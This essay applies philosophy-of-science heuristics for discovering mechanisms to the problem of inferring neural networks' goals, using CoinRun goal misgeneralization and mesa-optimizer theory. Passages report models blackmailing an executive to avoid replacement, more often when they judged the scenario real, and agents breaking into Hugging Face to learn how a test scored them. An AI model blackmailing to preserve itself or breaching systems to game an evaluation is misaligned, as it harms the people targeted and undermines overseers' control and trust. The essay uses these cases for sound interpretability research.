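# Heuristics of mechanism discovery and their use in forming hypotheses about the goals of neural networks

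## Mechanisms, heuristics and what it means for a network to have a goal

Heuristics of mechanism discovery are strategies scientists use to form hypotheses about how a system produces its behaviour. Philosophers of science have described them mostly from cases in biology and psychology. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how researchers divide a system into functions and parts, and Lindley Darden, partly with Carl Craver, studied how geneticists and molecular biologists built, tested and repaired their accounts of mechanisms. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability face a similar task when they try to find out how a neural network works inside. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted.

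People want to know whether a network has a goal and, if so, what it is. Suppose a small network steers a simulated warehouse robot. Whenever the battery runs low, the robot drives to the charging station, even when obstacles block the direct route. An observer would naturally say that it wants to recharge, but several internal mechanisms would produce the same behavior. The network might estimate future battery charge and choose movements that raise it. It might score places by how close they are to the bright lamp above the station, so that charging is a by-product. Or it might not score anything and instead have many learned responses, such as turning right when the battery is low and there is a wall on the left.

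*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that many algorithms can solve the same task, so a network's success does not show which of them it runs. Experiments on the network's internals can distinguish between the candidates, but someone has to think of a candidate before anyone can test for it. A footnote in the paper suggests that the strategies Darden and Craver codified could help interpretability researchers understand their own methods and perhaps find new ones. Whether those strategies amount to a usable procedure for forming hypotheses about a network's goals is an open question, and the answer depends first on what a mechanism is.

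### What a mechanism is

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In their example, one nerve cell signals another by releasing molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Machamer and colleagues insist on both because a list of entities leaves out what produces the change. If a mechanism is written as A→B→C, the arrows represent the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next, and an arrow for which nobody can name an activity marks a gap in the explanation.

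In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) prefer to define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by means of its parts, their operations and their organization. For example, the heart pumps blood because its chambers contract and relax and its valves block the return flow, all in the right order. They worry that describing mechanisms as having a start and a finish keeps attention on linear processes, when a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to its surroundings. This worry also applies to the robot, because each movement changes what its camera picks up next.

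Stuart Glennan and others later settled on a minimal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) adopts. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts that, through their organized activities and interactions, are responsible for the phenomenon. The definition doesn't require regularity or function, so that it can include mechanisms that work only once and mechanisms that serve no purpose. It also doesn't require cleanly separable modules, which is prudent because Bechtel now holds that biological mechanisms often share components and have much less sharp boundaries than his earlier work assumed. Omitting function helps with networks because a researcher can look for the mechanism behind the robot's driving without presupposing that the driving is *for* anything.

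All these definitions share four elements: a phenomenon, parts, activities and organization. The phenomenon comes first because it determines what belongs to the mechanism and what is merely nearby. Each field describes parts down to a certain level. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules, ions and the larger structures of the cell. Neural networks are unusual because anyone can inspect their lowest level in full, but it consists only of multiplication and addition, which explain almost nothing about why the robot drives to the charger. Researchers therefore have to find parts at some higher level, without an existing list to work from.

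### Search under limited capacity

The notion of a heuristic in this literature comes from Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell described problem solving as search. On their account, a problem has an initial state, a target state, permitted moves and constraints on the path, and a solution is a series of moves from the initial state to the target state. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) use chess to show why nobody can search every path. With M moves available at each of n steps, there are Mⁿ paths, so a game of 60 moves with an average of 30 legal options at each has 30⁶⁰ paths, roughly 10⁸⁸.

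People have limited memory, attention and patience, which Simon called bounded rationality. So they search only a small part of the space of possible solutions, and they choose that part by assuming something about what a solution must look like. These assumptions are heuristics. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher William Wimsatt's work contrasts heuristics, which are rules of thumb, with algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer.

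Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, condenses Bechtel and Richardson's account of heuristics into three properties. Heuristics are fallible, in that they may give no answer or a wrong one. They are systematically biased, because each rests on assumptions about its domain and goes wrong wherever those assumptions fail. They are also efficient, because the same assumptions cut the search space down to a manageable size.

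Two early computer programs illustrate the trade-off between efficiency and generality. DENDRAL identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements such as mass spectra. It generated the structures that chemical bonding and stability allow, predicted the spectrum each would give, and picked the best fit. It was very efficient but useless outside organic chemistry. BACON searched for simple numerical laws in data from any field, and it recovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own figures. However, it could only find laws that had one of the few mathematical forms it tried.

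Systematic bias matters when researchers carry a heuristic from one science into another. Bechtel and Richardson's strategies assume near-decomposability, meaning that a system's parts interact much more strongly within subsystems than between them. Cells satisfied this assumption well enough for research to proceed, but successes in biochemistry do not show whether a trained network does. Ylikoski concedes that the heuristic may have reached its limits with the brain, but holds that a strategy with past successes is better than none when nobody can offer a concrete alternative.

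The search for a network's goal is also less well defined than chess. Bechtel and Richardson call a problem ill defined when neither the standard for a correct solution nor the shape of the search space is clear, and they consider this normal in science. There is no list of a network's possible goals. Someone who considers only goals about things a person would name, such as chargers and lamps, has narrowed the search, probably without noticing, and will miss a goal about a statistical pattern in the camera's pixels.

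### Whether discovery can have a method

For much of the twentieth century, leading philosophers of science thought it was not their job to advise on how to find hypotheses. Hans Reichenbach held that logic applies to the relation between a finished theory and the facts, and that no logical rules exist from which one could build a "discovery machine" to take over the work of the genius. Karl Popper disagreed with Reichenbach's circle about whether evidence can ever verify a theory, but he agreed that how a new idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychology.

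Philosophers of mechanism reply that a person looking for a mechanism already knows a lot about what she will find. Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, lists the constraints. A mechanism has parts and activities, the parts have locations and connections, the activities have an order and a duration, and each stage gives rise to the next. Any of these constraints can rule out a guess. For example, a protein is a chain of amino acids joined by strong chemical bonds, so a proposed mechanism for making proteins must include something that can form those bonds, and a proposal without such a step is incomplete before any experiment is done. Darden, Pal and colleagues, in *The Product Guides the Process*, apply the idea to medicine with diagrams of disease mechanisms that mark what is not yet known, so that researchers can see what to investigate next.

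Darden's rules narrow down where to look, but they don't refute Reichenbach's claim that rules cannot replace the creative act. DENDRAL comes closest to a discovery machine because it generated its own candidates, but it could do this only because chemists had supplied the physical constraints on what counts as a possible molecule. The more a researcher knows about the product of discovery, the more that knowledge guides the search. A researcher who looks for "a goal" in a network, meaning only that the network behaves purposefully, knows almost nothing about the product and will get almost no guidance.

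### Description or advice

Bechtel and Richardson propose some of the same strategies as Darden but make different claims for them. They aim for psychological realism, meaning that their heuristics should approximate how people actually reason, and they use historical cases to see how much of the course of research those heuristics explain. To avoid simply picking cases that fit, they start from heuristics that have independent support, following the model of Miriam Solomon's study of the dispute over continental drift. Psychologists had already shown that people give too much weight to vivid, first-hand evidence. Solomon used this finding to explain why scientists with personal experience of the plants, animals and rocks of the southern hemisphere were more likely to accept drift than colleagues who worked mainly on the northern hemisphere, even though the same data were available to everyone.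 Bechtel and Richardson admit that their own heuristic lacks experimental support of that quality.

They hope to judge strategies as well as describe them, by recording where each one succeeds and fails. The standard they judge by must be one that human beings can meet.

Darden makes a weaker claim. Her strategies are "compiled hindsight", lessons drawn from historical cases, and she calls them advisory. She claims that scientists could have used them, whether or not they did. She does not claim that the list is complete, or that any strategy on it will help in a given case.

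Darden's modest version is more useful for studying networks because it can be tested practically, by checking whether following the strategy produces candidates that survive experiment. That test does not depend on what a biochemist was thinking in 1955. One weakness of her version, as the word "hindsight" suggests, is that her examples come largely from successful discoveries, so they cannot show how often the same reasoning failed.

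On the realist version, if people need these shortcuts because human memory and attention are limited, an automated search with more of both might manage without some of them. Bechtel and Richardson allow for this when they write that other organisms might impose other assumptions, though they add that any searcher facing a complex problem will inevitably make some.

### Stages and grades of a hypothesis

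Darden divides discovery into a repeating cycle of construction, evaluation and revision, in which researchers propose a candidate mechanism, test it against evidence, and change it in response to what went wrong. The division is helpful because people often treat a strategy for constructing a hypothesis as evidence that the hypothesis is true. A familiar template or a good analogy is a reason to test a hypothesis, but a much weaker reason to believe it.

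Over repeated cycles of revision, a hypothesis can move from how-possibly to how-plausibly to how-actually. Darden (2001) uses these three grades in *Discovering Mechanisms*, which sketches a computer system for discovering mechanisms, with a simulator, a library of components and abstract mechanism types, and a module that proposes and revises candidates. A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon. A how-plausibly account also fits what else researchers know about the system. A how-actually account describes the mechanism that does produce the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "how-actually-enough" because the accuracy needed depends on the purpose, and it adds that a how-possibly account may already be true without anyone knowing it.

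Justus Liebig's 1842 theory of nutrition, which Bechtel and Richardson describe, shows how far a hypothesis can get at the lowest grade. Liebig knew the chemical composition of what animals eat and excrete. Because food is more complex than what is excreted, he assumed that animals only break food down, and from this he worked out a complete set of the chemical changes in between. His scheme agreed with all the data he used, but it was wrong. Claude Bernard's physiological work later showed that animals also build up substances they need. Liebig had inferred what happens inside an animal from its inputs and outputs, without examining the inside, and anyone who infers a network's goal from its behaviour is in the same position.

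### The inside of a network

Researchers can look inside a network whenever they want, which was not possible with Liebig's animals. A network takes in numbers, in the robot's case the camera image and the battery reading, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training sets the weights. The programmers choose a score for performance, perhaps a point for every parcel delivered and a large penalty for a flat battery, and an automatic procedure changes the weights over many trials, in small steps that tend to improve the score. The score is part of the training procedure, and nothing in that procedure requires the finished network to contain a representation of the score or of batteries.

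Activations are the numbers that a network's units compute while processing an input. They change from one input to the next, while the weights of a trained network stay the same. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or of the network's own processing. Many researchers now suspect that features are spread across many units, as directions in the space of all possible activations. Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" can refer to either the pattern or the thing it stands for, so "the lamp feature" may mean a direction in activation space or the lamp itself. A circuit is a connected subset of the network's components that carries out one task.

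Researchers examine this mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some property, such as the distance to the lamp, from the network's activations. If it predicts well on new cases, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network and observe how its behaviour changes. They can remove a component (ablation), replace its activations with ones recorded on a different input (patching), or add a chosen pattern to the activations (steering). If they add the pattern for "lamp on the left" while the charger is in plain view on the right, and the robot turns left, the result gives real support to the lamp hypothesis.

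In both cases, someone had to choose the property or component beforehand. Automatic feature extraction shifts some of the difficulty to interpretation, since researchers must then guess what each pattern in a long list contributes.

### Goals in behaviour and goals inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), a conceptual paper without experiments, calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective, which need not match the score that the programmers used in training. Both differ from the *behavioural* objective, which is what the system appears to pursue, judging only by what it does. Whether a system is an optimizer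 depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot establish it. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

All three versions of the warehouse robot have the same behavioural objective as long as nobody changes the warehouse. If someone moves the lamp, one robot still drives to the charger, another follows the lamp and runs out of power, and the robot with the learned responses may do either or get stuck in a corner. The difference matters in practice because experiments on goal misgeneralization have produced networks that competently pursue the wrong goal once conditions change.

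Explicit search is a demanding condition, and a network that doesn't meet it might still contain something worth calling a goal. For instance, it might hold a learned value for each location and turn toward the better ones without representing a plan. A broader definition covers both cases by treating a goal as an internal structure that represents or scores outcomes and steers the network's behaviour toward some of them. Under this definition, researchers can look for a part of the network that varies with outcomes and a route by which that part affects action. The warehouse robot that has only learned responses has no goal in this sense, however purposeful it looks.

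The behavioural sense of "goal" is still useful, because the search for a mechanism has to begin with a description of a phenomenon, such as "drives to the charger when the battery is low".

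## Deciding what to explain and where control lies

A description such as "drives to the charger when the battery is low" already contains two choices. Whoever wrote it mentioned the charger but not the lamp above it. They also treated the robot as responsible for the driving, even though the layout of the shelves affects where it goes too. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, call decisions of this kind choice points. A mistake in either choice can lead researchers to look for parts that don't exist.

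### What a description of the phenomenon contains

Craver and Darden (2013), in *In Search of Mechanisms*, ask for much more than a one-sentence description of the phenomenon. They want the precipitating conditions, which set it off. For the robot, these are a low battery and perhaps the end of a shift. They also want the inhibiting conditions, which stop the phenomenon even when something has triggered it, as a parcel on board might. Modulating conditions, which they ask for too, change how it happens, for instance by slowing the robot or sending it by another route. Finally, Craver and Darden want to know what happens under nonstandard conditions, which seldom or never arise in ordinary operation. In biology these include disease and laboratory preparations. In the warehouse, someone could move the lamp or cut the power to the charger.

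Every item on the list can rule out candidate mechanisms. If the robot sets off earlier when the charger is further away, its network could be estimating future battery charge, but it can't just be responding to a fixed battery level, because then the robot would leave at the same level whatever the distance. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers make too little use of such evidence. They recommend going beyond success rates on tasks to map edge cases, patterns of breakdown and the behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms.

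Researchers can also get the boundaries of the phenomenon wrong. They lump when they treat several phenomena as one, and memory is a well-known example. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of events. Yet he got better with practice at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. There is therefore no single mechanism of memory for researchers to find.

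Splitting is the mistake of treating one phenomenon as several. Burning coal and breathing seem to have little in common, but chemical measurements showed that both consume oxygen and give off carbon dioxide and heat. A researcher could split the robot's behavior by looking for one mechanism for avoiding people and another for avoiding forklifts, when the network just responds to moving objects in general.

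A phenomenon may also be fictional. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which observers detected as a slight brightening of a faint light. Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark, but the experimenters kept reporting the same readings, so a theory of N-rays had nothing to explain. Likewise, a robot that seems to avoid red boxes may have no mechanism for avoiding them if the boxes happen to stand in aisles where it has no deliveries.

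### Coins and the ends of levels

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a case in which two descriptions of a network's behaviour fit equally well until the researchers changed the conditions. They trained networks for 200 million steps to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. Software generates the levels, so a network cannot just memorise a route. The networks received a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the far right-hand end of the level during training.

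The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. In another experiment, they varied how often they moved the coin during training. Moving it in as few as 2% of the training levels made the network much less likely to miss it at test.

A researcher would look for different activations depending on whether the network's behavior is described as "gets the coin" or "reaches the end of the level". If the first description is right, some activations should change with the coin's position and affect which way the character moves. If they change but the movements stay the same, the network detects the coin but doesn't use it to choose where to move. To test the second description, the researcher would look for activations that track the wall at the end of the level or the distance left to travel.

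A third description, "moves right and jumps over things", also fits the result. If it is correct, the network is like the warehouse robot that has only learned responses, and there is no represented outcome to look for. Moving the coin cannot distinguish this description from the one about the end of the level, but building levels that end on the left might. The experiment by Langosco and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against the coin description, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement. Researchers later experimented on the internals of a related network of theirs, which was trained to find cheese in a maze.

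The 2% result shows that a few unusual levels can change what training produces, but it does not show that the resulting network has a single goal of getting coins. The network could combine a tendency to move right with a response to coins that come into view, and the two would rarely conflict.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied which levels to train on. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the network's score. They proved that a network can pursue the wrong goal and still come close to the best average score if the levels that expose the difference are rare enough. Training that minimises the worst-case regret rules this out, at least in theory, because a large gap on a single level makes the worst-case regret large. In their experiments on small grid worlds, regret-based training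 methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, although they didn't always find the ideal solution.

The same idea also applies to describing a phenomenon. One level in which the coin and the wall are far apart is much more useful for determining which one the network pursues than a thousand ordinary levels, which add almost nothing. Researchers who want a good description should focus on finding levels that separate the two.

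Similar ambiguities arise with much more capable systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Describing this as cheating leaves open at least two possible motives. The agents might have wanted the answers, or they might have wanted to find out how the test scored them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer rather than stealing answer keys. If so, a researcher who searched the model for a representation of the missing answers would be looking for the wrong thing, and hiding the answers better would not remove the motive.

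### Locating respiration in the cell

Once researchers have chosen a phenomenon to explain, they have to decide which system produces it. Bechtel and Richardson call this system the locus of control and use the history of research on respiration to show how scientists settled on one.

Poole recounts that in the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that burning coal uses oxygen to produce energy and carbon dioxide. Lavoisier concluded that respiration is a slow kind of combustion that happens in the lungs. The lungs were a reasonable first guess, since air leaves them with less oxygen and more carbon dioxide. But this change shows only where gases enter and leave the body, not where the body uses the oxygen and produces the carbon dioxide.

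The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange objected that if all the body's heat came from the lungs, they ought to be much hotter than the rest of the body. He suggested that oxygen dissolves in the blood and combines with carbon there as the blood circulates. In 1837 Gustav Magnus extracted gases from blood and found more oxygen in the blood leaving the lungs than in the blood returning to them. So oxygen travels beyond the lungs before the body uses it up, which counted against Lavoisier's view that it was used up in the lungs. But the result didn't show whether the oxygen is used up in the blood itself or in the tissues that the blood passes through.

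Lazzaro Spallanzani had already proposed that respiration takes place in the tissues. He found that tissue removed from an animal still absorbed oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide, even without lungs or circulation. His proposal took several decades to win general acceptance. In the 1870s Eduard Pflüger and his students supplied stronger evidence. They replaced the blood of frogs with a salt solution, and the frogs kept consuming oxygen at close to the normal rate, so the main chemical process could not be taking place in the blood.

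Pflüger also argued that the cells determine how much oxygen the body uses. As long as the supply is sufficient, he held, the rate of consumption depends on the state of the cell, and more oxygen or faster blood flow does not by itself raise it. This argument concerns control as well as location, because a process can take place inside a system while something outside sets its pace, as a river sets the speed of a water wheel. Pflüger had reason to think that the cell itself controlled the rate, and physiologists could go on to ask what inside the cell was responsible.

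This history contains two kinds of evidence for internal control. Experimenters can isolate a system to see whether the process continues, or vary what comes in from outside to see whether the process changes in response. Neither test is conclusive. Isolation can damage a system so much that the process stops for reasons unrelated to control, and a process may be unaffected by changes in supply only within the range tested.

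Researchers in other fields have located control outside the system they study. Strict behaviourism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, places the sources of behaviour in the environment and explains behaviour without mentioning internal psychological processes. A strict behaviourist would therefore explain the robot's driving by its history of rewards and what is in front of its camera, and would have no reason to examine the inside of the network.

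Burnston and Tramacere (2023) instead propose a distributed locus of control, which they think could be the starting point for a substantial revision of the notion of mental representation. Their proposal is attractive for studying networks that, like the robot's, affect their own next input. But if researchers spread control over everything that makes a difference, they lose the guidance that choosing a locus was supposed to give. For example, the robot's driving depends partly on the floor, but researchers should not look for the robot's goals there.

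### The locus of control in a language-model agent

The question is harder to answer for a language-model agent. A language model is a network that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when software around it passes on instructions, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back so that it can take the next step. Suppose such an agent runs a small online shop and keeps cutting prices to win customers. The goal of winning customers might be in the weights that training produced. It might also come from the prompt, which is the model's written instructions, or from a role the model has taken on, such as a ruthless shopkeeper. Or it might come from the surrounding software, if that software sends the model an hourly customer count with a request for ways to increase it.

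Researchers can use the physiologists' approach and change the model, the prompt or the software while keeping the rest the same. If they swap in a different model and the shop still cuts its prices, the price cuts don't depend on the first model's particular weights. If they rewrite the prompt to ask for profit and the price cuts continue, the prompt wasn't controlling them. Researchers can easily forget to change the software, but a loop that restarts the model until it reports success will make almost any model look persistent. If they then searched the network for a mechanism of persistence, they would be making Lavoisier's mistake.

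Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran comparisons of this sort in *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email, where the model found out that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the model's assigned goal clashed with the firm's new direction and it faced replacement, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the clash of goals and the threat, none of the models resorted to blackmail. Those models now have successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison is still relevant to where control lies, because behavior varied with both the model's weights and its situation.

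Neither fact settles where the goal was, which depends partly on which contrast needs explaining. If someone asks why the agent promotes this firm's interests rather than another's, the prompt is a good answer. If they ask why it acts on a prompt at all, or why it goes as far as blackmail when another model would stop, they have to look at the weights. The prompt may also create a goal inside the model. As the model reads an instruction to win customers, its activations may come to represent that outcome and steer what it writes next. This would count as an internal goal even though it disappears along with the prompt. A researcher who examined the same network without the instruction would not find this goal and might wrongly conclude that the network had none.

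A further difficulty is that a model speaking as a character with an ambition may not contain any fixed representation of what the character wants, beyond what it needs for the next few lines. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that is playing twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. The chatbot may not have settled on one. If the user reruns its last answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Many newer models write notes before they answer and could commit to an object there, but the example still works as a warning.

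Lynch and colleagues found some evidence that a model's behavior depends on what it takes its situation to be. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This is only a correlation, since what a model writes about its situation may not match the internal process that decides its action. Still, it suggests that "blackmails to avoid replacement" leaves out an important influence on the behavior.

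### Redescribing the phenomenon

Researchers sometimes fail repeatedly to find the parts responsible for a phenomenon because they started from a flawed description of it. Bechtel and Richardson call revising that description "reconstituting the phenomenon". Ylikoski explains that this can be necessary because researchers first pick out a system on the basis of common sense and older theories, both of which may be wrong. He quotes Cummins, Poirier and Roth's suggestion that "the visual system" may not be one system. Most of its modules may run quick loops from perception to action, more or less independently, without helping to build a conscious picture of the scene.

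Geneticists changed how they described what genes do. At first they linked genes to visible traits, such as eye colour in fruit flies. This helped them predict inheritance but explained poorly how a gene has its effect. Many genes influence eye colour, and a single gene often influences several traits. In the 1930s George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi transplanted tissue between fruit-fly larvae and found evidence that certain genes control substances needed to make eye pigment. Beadle and Edward Tatum then spent years trying to identify one of these substances, but a rival group identified it first.

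Beadle and Tatum stopped trying to discover the chemistry behind visible traits and instead looked for mutations that blocked chemical reactions biochemists already understood. They irradiated the bread mould *Neurospora*, grew its offspring on a rich medium, and tested which strains could no longer grow on a minimal one. If adding a particular vitamin restored growth, the mutation had presumably blocked a step in making that vitamin. Strauss (2016), in *Biochemical Genetics and Molecular Biology*, says that their 1941 publication of the method marked the start of a new era in experimental biology.

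Geneticists were now trying to explain a single chemical reaction rather than an eye colour. They summarised the new picture as "one gene, one enzyme", an enzyme being a protein that speeds up a reaction. They later had to amend this too, because some enzymes contain several protein chains specified by different genes. But the redescription had already been useful, because Beadle and Tatum could use it to work out which vitamin to add and what should happen when they did.

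A redescription of a network's goal should meet the same standard. After CoinRun, a researcher could keep revising the goal with each failure, from "gets the coin" to "reaches the end of the level" to "reaches a wall that looks like the end". A new description should also predict what the network will do in a level nobody has tried, because one that only accommodates the last failure explains nothing. For some networks, the better redescription may resemble the one Cummins and colleagues offer for vision, with several separate responses in place of one goal.

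Redescription is also the best answer to the worry that a goal description chosen too early determines everything researchers find later. The worry has good historical support. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson point out that biologists dismissed as irrelevant considerable evidence of inheritance through the mother, which did not fit the theory that all inheritance occurs through the cell nucleus. Psychologists have also found that people often fail to look for evidence against their own hypothesis, even when it is easy to get.

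Bechtel and Richardson nevertheless think a research strategy can lead to an increasingly realistic picture even from a badly distorted start, because failures show researchers where the distortion is. Lavoisier's account of the lungs and the gene for eye colour both support this view, although correcting Lavoisier took most of a century. The strategy depends on experiments that can fail noticeably, and some of the most common experiments on neural networks do so too rarely. Suppose a researcher believes that the CoinRun network's goal is to reach the coin and trains a probe to predict the coin's position. The probe may well succeed simply because the coin is in the image the network receives, and the researcher will then feel more confident in a description that the result did not test.

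Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the coin and watching where the network went. The probe could only have provided information about coins, but the network could go anywhere in the level, so where it went gave them a description they could investigate next.

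## Decomposition into functions and parts

A researcher who has settled on "runs to the end of the level" as the description of what the CoinRun network does, and expects to find the cause inside the network, still faces an enormous search. Decomposition makes the search smaller by breaking one hard problem into several easier ones. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts on average.

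Decomposition saves effort only if the parts can be checked separately. A researcher who splits a problem into ten pieces but cannot check any of them until the other nine are right is no better off than before. Much of the dispute about decomposition is over whether complex systems allow such checks.

### From the task down and from the parts up

Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* follows Bechtel and Richardson in distinguishing two kinds of decomposition. Functional decomposition breaks a complex activity, usually the phenomenon itself, into simpler activities that would make it up if something carried them out together or in the right order. A researcher begins with a description of the phenomenon and ends with a list of sub-tasks, each with an input and an output. For the warehouse robot, a researcher could write this list without looking inside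 the robot, and it might include estimating the remaining charge, working out the direction of the charger and choosing a turn.

Structural decomposition breaks a complex system into simpler parts and lists those parts and their connections. A researcher can make this list without any theory of what the system is doing.

Zednik uses research on how mammals see edges to show how decomposition into functions and decomposition into parts fit together. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and sorted the cells by what made them respond. Simple cells responded to light at particular places on the retina, and complex cells to bars of light at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel had identified some of the parts, but in Zednik's view they did not describe how those parts are organized or what each contributes to detecting an edge.

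David Marr and Ellen Hildreth worked from the task instead. In 1980 they proposed that a system could find edges, the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, in two steps. It could blur the image slightly to remove fine detail, then apply a mathematical operation whose result changes sign wherever brightness is changing fastest. They called these places zero-crossings. They then connected the sub-tasks to cells by showing that two neighbouring simple cells with complementary responses could together detect a single zero-crossing, and that a larger array of such pairs could detect an edge.

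Functional decomposition alone is not enough to identify a mechanism, because different sets of sub-tasks can produce the same result. Marr and Hildreth's procedure finds edges whether or not any brain uses it. Liebig's theory of nutrition was also a functional decomposition, and it fitted his data even though its steps were wrong.

An inventory of parts is not enough to explain how a system works. Biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the small worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Zednik points out that this map does not explain how the worm finds the source of a chemical, because it does not show which neurons and connections contribute to that behaviour or how. The stored weights of a neural network are an even more complete map, but they also do not show which parts of the network contribute to a given behaviour or how.

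Researchers therefore tend to move back and forth between listing sub-tasks and identifying parts. If they found that the battery reading enters the robot's network only at the last layer, they could rule out any list of sub-tasks in which an earlier layer uses the battery level to plan a route. A plausible list of sub-tasks can also suggest that two parts they had treated separately belong together.

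### Near-decomposability

This alternation works best in systems that Simon called nearly decomposable, where the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. He claims that each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, while the rooms may take days to reach the same temperature as each other. Once the temperature within a room is even, one thermometer is enough to measure it.

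A smaller version with four units makes the condition exact. Units *x*₁ and *x*₂ form one pair, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the other. Heat flows between the two members of a pair at a rate of 1 per degree of difference, and between any member of one pair and any member of the other at a rate of *e* per degree. The temperature of *x*₁ then changes according to

d*x*₁/d*t* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *e*(*y*₁ − *x*₁) + *e*(*y*₂ − *x*₁),

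and the other three units follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for *x*₂ from this one gives the rate at which the difference inside the pair shrinks, which is 2 + 2*e*. Averaging the equations within each pair and subtracting one average from the other shows that the difference between the pairs shrinks at a rate of 4*e*.

With *e* = 0.01, the rates are 2.02 and 0.04. Suppose the first pair starts at 10 and 6 degrees and the second at 4 and 0, so each pair has an internal difference of 4 and the averages are 6 apart. After 2 units of time, the internal differences have dropped to about 0.07, but the averages are still about 5.5 apart. A researcher who had studied one pair alone would have expected its internal difference to shrink at a rate of 2 and its average to stay constant, and both predictions would have been nearly right.

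With *e* = 0.5, the rates are 3 and 2. By the time the internal differences have dropped to 0.07, the gap between the averages has fallen from 6 to about 0.4. There is no period in which each pair has settled while the pairs remain apart. A researcher who studied only one pair would get both predictions badly wrong.

Even when *e* is 0.5, however, the system can still be divided in another way. The difference inside the first pair, the difference inside the second and the gap between the averages each shrink at a fixed rate, regardless of the other two. These quantities are combinations of units, so someone who considered only single units or groups of units as possible parts would miss them. A system that can't be divided in one way may therefore be divisible in another. The equations guarantee this here because each flow is proportional to a difference. Neural networks apply non-linear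 functions at every layer, so such a division may not exist in them, but the possibility that it does is one reason researchers look for parts among combinations of neurons.

Simon also argued that complex systems in nature will usually be nearly decomposable. He imagined two watchmakers whose work is often interrupted. One builds stable sub-assemblies of a few parts each and loses little when she stops, while the other has to start the whole watch again and takes about 4,000 times as long. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, acknowledge the objection that evolution does not assemble components one after another, but think it misses Simon's point that modular systems are more stable when disturbed.

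That argument applies only weakly to trained networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and no part has to be stable on its own before the rest is finished. Modularity might still help a network handle varied inputs, but researchers have to determine experimentally how modular a given network is.

### Systems that resist division

Critics of the mechanists think that many important systems are not nearly decomposable. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience, which studies large networks of brain cells, contains explanations that satisfy neither. They say these explanations rely on the pattern of connections across the whole network and on how its activity changes over time. Mechanists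 must then either accept these as counterexamples or broaden the idea of a mechanism to include them. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, adds that an account of mechanisms may become trivial if it no longer requires explaining a whole by its parts.

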